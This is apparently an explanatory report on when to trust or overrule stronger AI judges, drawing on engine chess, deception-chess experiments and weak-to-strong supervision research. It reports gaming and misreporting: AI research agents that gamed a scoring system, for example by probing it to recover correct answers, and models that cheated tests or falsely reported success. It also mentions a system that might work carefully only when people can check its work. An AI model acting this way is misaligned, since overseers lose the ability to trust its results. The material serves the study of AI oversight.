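A company could likewise ask its AI reviewer for separate ratings of a safety case, and decide how much each rating counts before seeing any of them. This would make the verdict more consistent and easier to question. But adding up ratings lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, as good grades can offset a low test score. Excellent work in the rest of a safety case would not make up for running the main test on the wrong version of the model.

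## What does engine-assisted chess show about overruling a stronger player?

Doctors and parole boards often used the same formula for years, while chess players have had to work with programs, called engines, that kept improving. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and within a few years engines were stronger than any human. Anyone who overrode an engine after that was overruling a better player, and soon saw how the game turned out.

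### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help during a game, including engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament in June 2005 using four engines on three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who had his own computers and help from a colleague rated above 2600. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher than the winners. Without a computer, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

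The winners' own chess skill can't have helped them much. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the person in a human-engine team usually decided which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues that found no relationship between people's results in ordinary tournaments and the same people's results in freestyle ones. Krakowski and colleagues suggested that freestyle players needed other skills, such as knowing how to configure an engine.

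One surprising win does not show how much people added in general. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined all eight events in the same series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 freestyle performances, each at least 100 moves long, with 849 by engines playing alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. When he measured how often players chose the same move as Stockfish, freestyle teams gave 85 of the 100 best performances. When he measured how much players' moves worsened their positions, the teams fell just short of matching the engines under both versions of the calculation.

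The measures can disagree because Stockfish's second-ranked move counts as a failure to match whether it is nearly as good as the first or loses the game. Regan's earlier study evaluated moves with the engine Rybka 3. Many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which may be why their moves matched it. Using Stockfish 4 removes most of this problem, but a good human idea that the engine underrated would still count as a mistake. Teams of people and engines consistently won these tournaments, but their moves do not clearly show that adding a person reduced errors.

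### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein used two chess programs to study how a team should decide whose move to play. One, Maia, learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur. It chooses the same move as a human player more than half the time. The other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. Neither program looked ahead before choosing a move.

If both programs chose the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a manager picked one of the two moves. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a weak version of the engine Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The table gives the average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

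| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained only on results | 0.54 |
| Team with an oracle as manager | 0.80 |

A manager that chose at random scored between Maia and Leela, so simply mixing their moves did not help.

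The chess expert was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever of the two moves it rated higher. Playing alone with its deepest search, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent. As a manager, it never raised the team's score much above 0.50, however deeply it searched. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert overestimated the players, because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to supply the later moves. For example, a sacrifice might win only if an exact move follows five turns later. The expert would find that move, but if neither Maia nor Leela suggests it, the team has given up a piece for nothing. A brilliant scientist could make the same mistake by approving an experiment that the team lacks the skill to carry out.

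The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. It saw only the position, not the two proposed moves, and chose whether to play Maia's move or Leela's. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the two disagreed and played the game out once from each move, with the current manager settling later disagreements. They used the results to train a better manager, then repeated the process. The manager learned which positions each player handled well, given how the team would continue.

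It did learn something about chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined which squares most influenced its decisions and found that it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. But it gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves, so it was probably not predicting the moves and judging them as an expert would.

They also tried to explain the manager's choices using familiar features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely the king could move. No single feature made much difference. When they trained a simple weighted formula to do the manager's job, it chose the same player every time, so it was useless here, unlike Dawes's crude formulas, which had beaten human experts. A neural network that combined the features in more complicated ways helped, though less than the original manager. The manager's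 decisions about when to trust each player were therefore illegible too, and the only evidence for relying on them was the team's results.

At each disagreement, the oracle tried both moves, played each game out against the actual opponent, and then went back and chose the move that had turned out better, which no real manager can do. Its score shows that choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves could improve results much more than the other managers did.

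### When the engine is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three progressively stronger versions of Leela and the same Maia. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.50. With the first version, both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the other two, neither manager improved on Leela. The oracle still did, by occasionally choosing Maia's move. Maia's valuable moves were now rare, and the managers could not pick them out.

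A manager can stop being useful in this way without getting worse at its job. Suppose a manager recognises two-thirds of the cases in which the weaker player is right, and mistakenly overrides the stronger player in 5% of the others. If the weaker player is right in 40 of 100 disagreements, the manager makes about 27 good overrides and 3 bad ones. If the weaker player is right in only 3 of 100, the same manager makes 2 good overrides and about 5 bad ones. If good and bad overrides matter equally, the manager would do better in the second case never to override. A research team that has often corrected its AI assistant could reach this point after an upgrade, even if the team's judgment has not changed.

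No people took part in these games, and each trained manager learned to work with one pair of players against one opponent. Human freestyle players could also do more than pick between two moves. They could have an engine search further into a move it had rejected, which is how some correspondence players say they beat engines.

### What people still add

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, argues in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place, and that the best players do not let engines choose their moves.

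His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to a square that engines had long rejected, because the move seemed to lose a knight. Edwards saw that he could answer by sacrificing the bishop, an attack he had written a book about. When he had the engine analyse the position after the sacrifice, it evaluated the position as winning for him. He overruled the engine's first evaluation, but he used the engine to check his reasoning before he played the move. A research team could similarly ask its AI assistant to assume that an experiment the assistant dismissed has produced a certain result, and then to reconsider the plan.

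Edwards overrode his engines only in the kinds of position where he had seen engines fail. When he had black in the final, some opponents chose lines with a forced path to equality, and he let the computer find the draw. He also thinks Russian players did badly in a recent team event mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers, so even in his view players depend heavily on their machines.

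Edwards was less hopeful in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He wrote that newer neural-network engines had changed everything, and that long manoeuvring behind locked pawns might be the main hope left for human players. He had tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. It took him 37 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn to the square he wanted, and the game still ended in a draw after 119 moves. Edwards won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error. Of the 136 games, 119 were drawn, and one player lost 13 of the other 17.

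Draws have become even more common since then. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) writes that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. Nickel also helped organise a trial of a scoring system that separates better draws from worse ones. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 54% of the games in the 34th world final had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws. Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players can agree to a draw early when the position is even.

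So many draws make it hard to tell whether people still add anything. Suppose an engine played alone in these tournaments, and teams with a human beat it three times as often as they lost to it. If 98% of the games were draws, the teams would have about 12 wins and 4 losses after 800 games, which could still be luck. Even a real human advantage would now change very few results.

Programs have also taken over the freestyle players' job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of its chess program AlphaZero, each with a different style of play, and switches to another version when one gets stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, including on puzzles that are usually hard for engines.

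A weaker player can sometimes see a mistake that a stronger one misses. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention researchers who trained a program to beat a superhuman program at the board game Go. People could easily beat the new program, even though they would have lost to the superhuman one. So even when one player is much stronger on average, there may be a whole class of positions in which overruling it would be right. But someone has to discover that class first, and in Go that took a program trained for the purpose.

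### When the adviser may be lying

Edwards's engines could be wrong, but they were not designed to make him lose. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment in which each player would get advice from a much stronger program, designed either to help the player or to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind of program, but not which kind they had.

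A player who knows nothing can benefit from following an adviser who is probably lying. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an adviser who knows which one is honest 20% of the time. Following the advice wins at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Deciding whether to follow advice is harder in chess because most players can do better than guess, and a bad move can ruin a good position. Miller and colleagues also expected honest advisers to have trouble winning trust, because the best move may look strange to a weaker player and a dishonest adviser can say anything that an honest one can.

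Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, tried a small version of this. *Deception Chess* (2023), by an organiser called Zane, describes the first game. Alex, rated roughly 800 to 900, played a computer opponent that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Zane and two other people, with ratings of up to about 1600, advised Alex in a group chat. Zane was honest, but the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some of the advisers were lying, but not which ones.

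Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Alex had mostly judged the suggested moves and avoided any that looked risky, instead of trying to work out whom to trust. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

An adviser's honesty was sometimes a poor guide to the quality of the advice. On move 21, Zane honestly recommended a queen move that might have lost the game. One of the liars argued against it by making up a claim that the opponent could trap the queen. Alex took the liar's advice, and an engine later showed that the claim was true. Later in the game, Zane suggested a good sacrifice, but Alex rejected it because it looked too suspicious, much as Miller and colleagues had predicted.

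In a second game, a newcomer to chess had three advisers rated around 1900, again one honest and two dishonest. With time running out, the newcomer followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The opponent then took the newcomer's queen and won. Because the gap in skill was so large, the advisers could explain little beyond the next move or two and had to argue from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can do as well as an honest one.

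Zane organised only these two games, which are too few to show much about how often weak players would be fooled. The participants also pointed out that in the first game the gap in skill was small, and that the computer began playing so badly that one liar, who had spent the game building trust, never had a chance to exploit it. The newcomer in the second game had sometimes misread chess notation and had not realised that there were two liars. Readers disagreed about whether this confusion spoiled the test. One argued that it belonged in the experiment, because people who take advice from AI on alignment will also be confused and short of time.

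Another LessWrong user, Richard Willis, had readers judge single positions in *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote the arguments for both an honest and a dishonest adviser. In the first position, three readers, one rated 2100, all chose the dishonest adviser's move, though it was only slightly worse. In the second position, readers could question the advisers. One reader asked several good questions, then trusted the dishonest adviser with 75% confidence and chose a move that turned a winning position into a losing one. The reader never asked the honest adviser about the opponent's strongest reply, which the dishonest adviser dismissed in its opening argument. Questioning an adviser helps only if the player can tell which claim to question, and a player who can tell might not need the adviser.

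### Every game has a result

Chess players can learn from these mistakes because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Edwards could see where his engines had failed, and Willis's reader soon found out which adviser had lied. Shoresh and Loewenstein's manager learned entirely from the results of games that started from more than 28,000 opening positions.

A research team that chooses experiments can collect similar evidence, though far more slowly. Miller and colleagues suggested making the player pick a move before seeing any advice, so that the experimenters could tell when the advice changed the player's mind. The team could likewise write down its own choice of experiment before seeing the assistant's recommendation. When the two choices differ and computing time is cheap, it could run both experiments, which is roughly what the oracle did at every disagreement. After a few hundred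 such cases, the team might know which kinds of decision it still makes better than the assistant, at least until the assistant is next upgraded.

When an AI reviewer rejects a safety case, the company cannot try both accepting and rejecting the case and compare the results. Its researchers could therefore override the reviewer for years without learning whether their overrides were mostly sound, like Edwards's against Lobanov, or mostly mistaken, like the newcomer's capture of the rook.

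## Can a weaker supervisor train a judge better than itself?

The chess program Leela became strong without a strong teacher because it could learn from the result of every game it played against itself. An AI system that judges safety research will often lack such results. Its developers can train it on researchers' opinions instead, but a system worth consulting may already be a better judge than the researchers who rate it. Training a more capable model on the labels or feedback of a less capable supervisor is called weak-to-strong supervision.

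### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of human supervisors. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

For each task, they first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. They measured the student's success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

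PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This last result is the most worrying for research judgment, because choosing the better of two proposals is more like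 choosing the better of two replies than like solving a chess puzzle.

Burns and colleagues found ways to improve these results, but none worked everywhere. One method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Another method trained a model slightly larger than the supervisor, then used that model to supervise a larger one, and so on. This improved results on chess puzzles but did not improve predictions of people's preferences.

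### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large model has learned a great deal from text before anyone gives it labels, so the labels may only need to show it which of its abilities to use. Similarly, someone who already speaks French can tell from a bad phrasebook that they should answer in French, and then speak better French than the phrasebook contains.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Suppose a supervisor labels research proposals as promising or unpromising and gets 30% wrong at random. A student that can tell which proposals are alike can be more accurate than the supervisor by using the majority label in each group. If all the proposals in a group deserve the same label, the majority of 11 labels will be wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels less than 0.01% of the time.

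Suppose another supervisor is right about 90% of proposals but always misjudges the other 10%, which are all of one recognisable kind, such as projects lasting more than a year. The student can match every label by learning to misjudge long projects too, and extra labels will only reinforce the mistake. It will also be right 90% of the time, for a PGR of 0, which makes it a worse judge than the student trained by the supervisor who was right 70% of the time.

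Burns and colleagues found that a student able to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly barely improved on the supervisor, while a student trained on equally accurate labels with random errors did much better than its labels. In another test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could match the labels simply by repeating it. The average PGR (performance gap recovered) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. When they rewarded the student for confidence, PGR fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05.

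In their ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This may not hold when the supervisors are people. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to predict than a small model's mistakes. It could then get a perfect score by predicting what its raters will say, as Christiano feared.

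The students may also have had an easier task because similar questions, with answers, had probably appeared in the text they learned from. No existing text demonstrates research judgment better than any human's. Burns and colleagues tested whether labels could draw out an ability that a model had never seen demonstrated, using image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. A supervisor that classified 56.6% of images correctly trained a student that reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so the PGR was about 0.4.

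### What the student inherits

Theoretical work from 2026 makes the difference between copied and filtered mistakes more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study simple students that can represent some patterns but not others. They divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part it filters out:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

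student's error = inherited part + student's own minimum error

The student's minimum is the error it would make even if it learned from correct answers. The student beats its supervisor when the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than this minimum. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if, for instance, the supervisor's error had parts of 4 and 1, the student's minimum was 2, and the student inherited only the 1 in the first situation and only the 4 in the second. A company that chose its most accurate researchers to train an AI judge might therefore not get the most accurate judge.

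More labels help when the supervisor's mistakes are random, but they may not when the supervisor has learned something wrong, because it will repeat the same mistake in similar cases. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a student and a supervisor that learn in exactly the same way. In many cases the student outperforms the supervisor only if it receives a moderate number of labels, since it learns too little from too few and reproduces the supervisor's mistakes if given too many. The paper notes that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models, where additional labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

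Burns and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on preferences and 0.15 on language questions, but they could find that moment only by comparing the student's answers with the correct ones.

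How far a student can surpass its teacher depends on what a theory assumes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks in which the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions the student gains less, or nothing. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows how a supervisor's labels can draw out knowledge the student already has, but in the paper's model the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the labels can do this.

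Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. In their tests of hundreds of partly trained versions of real language models, the models began to beat their supervisors only after learning enough from ordinary text. A company therefore cannot expect its researchers' ratings to create good judgment in a model that has not already acquired something like it.

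### Choosing which labels to trust

An obvious remedy for the supervisor's wrong labels is to discard them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network, called a trust function, that uses the weak model's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate whether that answer is right. The network first learns from questions with known answers. It then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

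In one experiment, a weak model answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations correctly. A stronger student model scored 73.8% before any training and 74.7% after training on a random selection of the weak model's answers. Training on the trusted answers instead raised its score to 80.9%, almost as high as the 81.2% it reached when trained on correct answers. The method also worked on competition mathematics, where one weak model solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

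Some students did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. One solved 44.1% of chess puzzles after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on the official solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter kept easier puzzles more often, which helped smaller students. It also sometimes kept a move that differed from the official solution but was better. When they used each student to train the next larger one, the last student solved 48.2%. But in another family of models, the best student solved only 41.5% with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with the official solutions.

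The trust function needs questions with known answers. It worked on new questions from a different source if they had the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A research team might train one on past choices between experiments and use it to filter opinions about new choices, but the team would have much less reason to trust it to filter opinions about whether a safety argument holds.

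### When the preferences change

A student can also beat its supervisor on the dataset it was trained on and fail on very similar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on a weak model's preferences between replies, using one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness. They then tested the students on other datasets about the same quality, where different people had chosen between replies under different instructions. Students that did well on the original dataset often gained little on the others, or did worse than their supervisors.

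One student had a PGR of 15.375 on its original dataset but a slightly negative score for transfer to another. A PGR can be this high because the formula divides by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, which can be very small. If the supervisor scores 70.0% and the ceiling is 70.1%, a student that scores 71.5% has a PGR of 15, though it is only 1.5 percentage points better than its supervisor. An overseer who sees a high PGR should therefore ask for the supervisor, student and ceiling scores.

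Le and colleagues got more reliable results by discouraging large changes to the student's internal representations during training. This method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its weak supervisor on a different helpfulness dataset.

Another approach is to use several weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that learns which of them to rely on, starting with examples on which they all agree. If the supervisors share a mistake, a student trained this way would learn it first. Li and Cai prove that comparing supervisors' answers reveals how their errors differ but not the error they have in common.

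### Nine copies of Claude work on the problem

Weak-to-strong supervision has also become a test of how well AI systems do research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. The supervisor and student were small open models, and the main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

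One of their methods resembles the example of random mistakes. It kept the half of the labels that best fitted which examples the student treated as similar, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label, and it had a PGR of 0.75. A method like this can remove scattered mistakes, but if a supervisor misjudges every long project, the labels on long projects will be consistent with one another and the method won't remove the mistake.

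The copies could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test questions. Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full-scale training system. The score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's preferences, which the method needed to correct the labels.

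The copies of Claude also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some trained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that scored best. They also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They fixed some of the weaknesses, but the copies found new ones. Anthropic was able to detect these entries, and disqualified them, because people could understand the methods and knew the correct answers.

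Anthropic later gave newer agents a different set of problems, in which they had to reduce specific failures in other models. It described this work as comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested on an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

### Training a judge of research

Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train its automated researchers to evaluate fuzzy work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. This would extend the method from tasks with an answer key to tasks where people are the supervisors and the answers are disputed.

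Some of the supervisors' mistakes would be easy to filter out. In TASTE, for instance, researchers sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal. A model trained on thousands of ratings could average out such errors and become more consistent than any of its raters, like the formulas Dawes fitted to experts' judgments.

But researchers probably also share systematic mistakes, such as overrating a fashionable method or dismissing one that failed ten years ago for reasons that no longer apply. A language model pretrained on their writing can easily recognise these preferences, so training it on their ratings could teach it the mistakes as well.

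It would also be hard to tell whether this had happened, because calculating a PGR requires ground truth. Burns and colleagues had it for all their tasks, but pointed out that nobody will have it for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Suppose researchers are right in 75% of their yes-or-no verdicts, and an AI judge trained on those verdicts agrees with them 75% of the time. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if it disagrees only where they are right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong. With perfect accuracy as the ceiling, its PGR could be anything from −1 to 1.

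More opinions would not show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to a developer who has no correct answers, but the student does better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any method of telling them apart without correct answers will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two. Li and Cai also show that a limited number of correct answers can be enough, because the developer only has to learn the few facts that the unlabelled data do not determine.

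To test whether a judge gives better yes-or-no verdicts than its supervisors, we only need to check the cases where they disagree. The judge is better if it is right in more than half of them. Suppose an AI assistant sometimes recommends switching experiments when its team would not. The team can run both experiments in 50 such cases, and if the assistant was right in 35 of them, that is good evidence that it makes this kind of choice better than the team does. With safety cases, a company may not be able to settle even one disagreement, so errors could go undetected.

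### Can skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Developers could avoid relying on people's opinions by training the judge only on tasks with known answers and hoping its skill carries over to other tasks. A judge trained this way would never have been rewarded for pleasing anyone. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, which might also make it better at predicting whether a model will scheme against its developers once in use. Similarly, doctors who have seen how thousands of ordinary cases turned out are usually better at judging an unusual one.

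Some evidence suggests that skills carry over between similar tasks. The trust functions were trained on easier problems and worked on competition mathematics. The copies of Claude developed their best method on chat replies, and it also worked on mathematics and code. In both cases, though, researchers could check the results on the new task.

Models transfer what they learn less reliably from easy cases to hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, using correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer from easy to hard questions across several subjects. On one set of school mathematics problems, models from one family transferred moderately well, while those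 from another hardly transferred at all.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on tasks with checkable answers to training on open-ended tasks. Models trained on ordinary chat, with replies scored by a reward model, improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. But rewards from an automatic checker improved open-ended work only up to a point, whatever tasks the models trained on. The models were small and wrote short answers without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that training on checkable tasks alone may not be enough, and that developers would still need a reward model, which usually learns from people's preferences.

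The gap between Claude Opus 5.0's results on TasteVal and on TASTE suggests the same conclusion, though mistakes by the researchers in TASTE may explain part of the gap.

Alternatively, the model may already have good judgment and need only a way to bring it out, not a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses no outside labels. One task was to guess whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, which language models do far better than people. Examples labelled by people failed to bring out the models' full skill. But the method depends on the model already connecting the task with the right concept. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

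The most prominent concept in a model may also not be the one its developers want. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy cases, on data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth. All the methods did worse, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. In research, whether experts would approve of a conclusion may be such a feature. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed without correct answers to check against.

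Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to get better at evaluating performance on the hard task in order to validate the easier training task. For example, a company could train a reviewer on thousands of small experiments with known results and confirm that it predicts the results of new ones well. The company would still need some safety cases whose right verdict it knew to learn whether that skill extends to judging a safety case.

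## How can judgment be tested when no outcome will settle the question?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them tried to deceive anyone. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people investigate the next. The results go into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is too optimistic, the company will release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

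Two parts of this work are especially hard to check. Researchers cannot safely put a model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these. Someone must also combine the results. Suppose ten papers each find that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and the 20% is the chance that the theory is false, there is a 20% chance that all ten are wrong. An assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper in it states its uncertainty correctly.

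Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI researchers' mistakes may be harder to spot. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may also look unlike human ones. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. Copies of one model also share their training, so they are more likely than a group of people to repeat each other's mistakes. AI systems can write far more papers than people can, which gives reviewers more hidden connections to find and less time to find them. Finally, an argument may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case nobody can find its errors by reading it.

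These are mostly predictions, though current models do misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Physicists corrected their mistaken belief in the aether by experiment. Alignment researchers can correct such errors the same way only while their models are too weak to do much damage. With a more dangerous model, the experiment that would prove the safety assessment wrong is releasing the model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports how Anthropic's agents reduced ten specific failures in other models. It cites this argument and cautions that its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

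An overseer therefore has to test an AI judge on other questions, where somebody knows the answers or at least how they must relate to each other.

### Withheld answers

An overseer can test a model's judgment by asking it about research published after its training data ends. The model cannot have read the results, but the overseer can look them up.

Experts do surprisingly poorly on such questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared an AI system with researchers at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. The system was right on 64.4% of 45 pairs of ideas, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores raised the experts' accuracy to only 60.0%. However, the system's lead over the majority vote was only seven pairs.

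*SciPredict* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted the results of 14% to 26% of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 5% of the time when they considered the result unpredictable and about 80% of the time when they considered it most predictable. A judge with a poor average can still be useful if it can identify the questions it will get right, so an overseer should record how confident the AI system was as well as whether it was correct.

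Answers can leak into these tests. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work, because the model cannot reliably identify which of its knowledge is too recent. The choice of questions can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of companies that shut down. Journalists write less about them afterward, so questions drawn from later news will rarely cover them, and a forecaster could do well by assuming every company in the test survives. Similarly, scientists publish successes more often than failures, so a test made from published papers could reward a judge that liked every idea. A laboratory can avoid this by using its own unpublished projects, including failed ones.

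*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* proposes withholding the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 from AI agents and checking how much of it they can rediscover. A commenter objected that a system might distinguish original research from work that people already know how to evaluate, and could then work carefully only when people were able to check the result. To prevent this, developers might have to withhold so much knowledge that the system would be of little use as a research assistant.

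Even without leaks, these tests contain only questions that someone has answered, usually by experiment, so they are weaker evidence of how well an AI reviewer judges a safety argument that no experiment has settled.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an AI reviewer has judged 300 independent cases with known answers and made no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls below 5% once *p* is above about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that the reviewer errs less than once in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake, and nobody has that many safety cases.

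The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the company made its 300 cases by writing ten versions of each of 30 situations, the reviewer may get all ten versions of a situation right or wrong together. The 300 cases would then be only as informative as 30 independent ones, and the company could only be confident that the error rate was below about 10%.

When a judge does make mistakes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

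margin = 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

Here *q* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of cases. A score of 60% on the 92 pairs in TASTE has a margin of 10 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate of agreement with the researchers could be from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same proposal could appear in several pairs. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,300 pairs, 25 times as many as ten researchers produced.

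### Planted flaws

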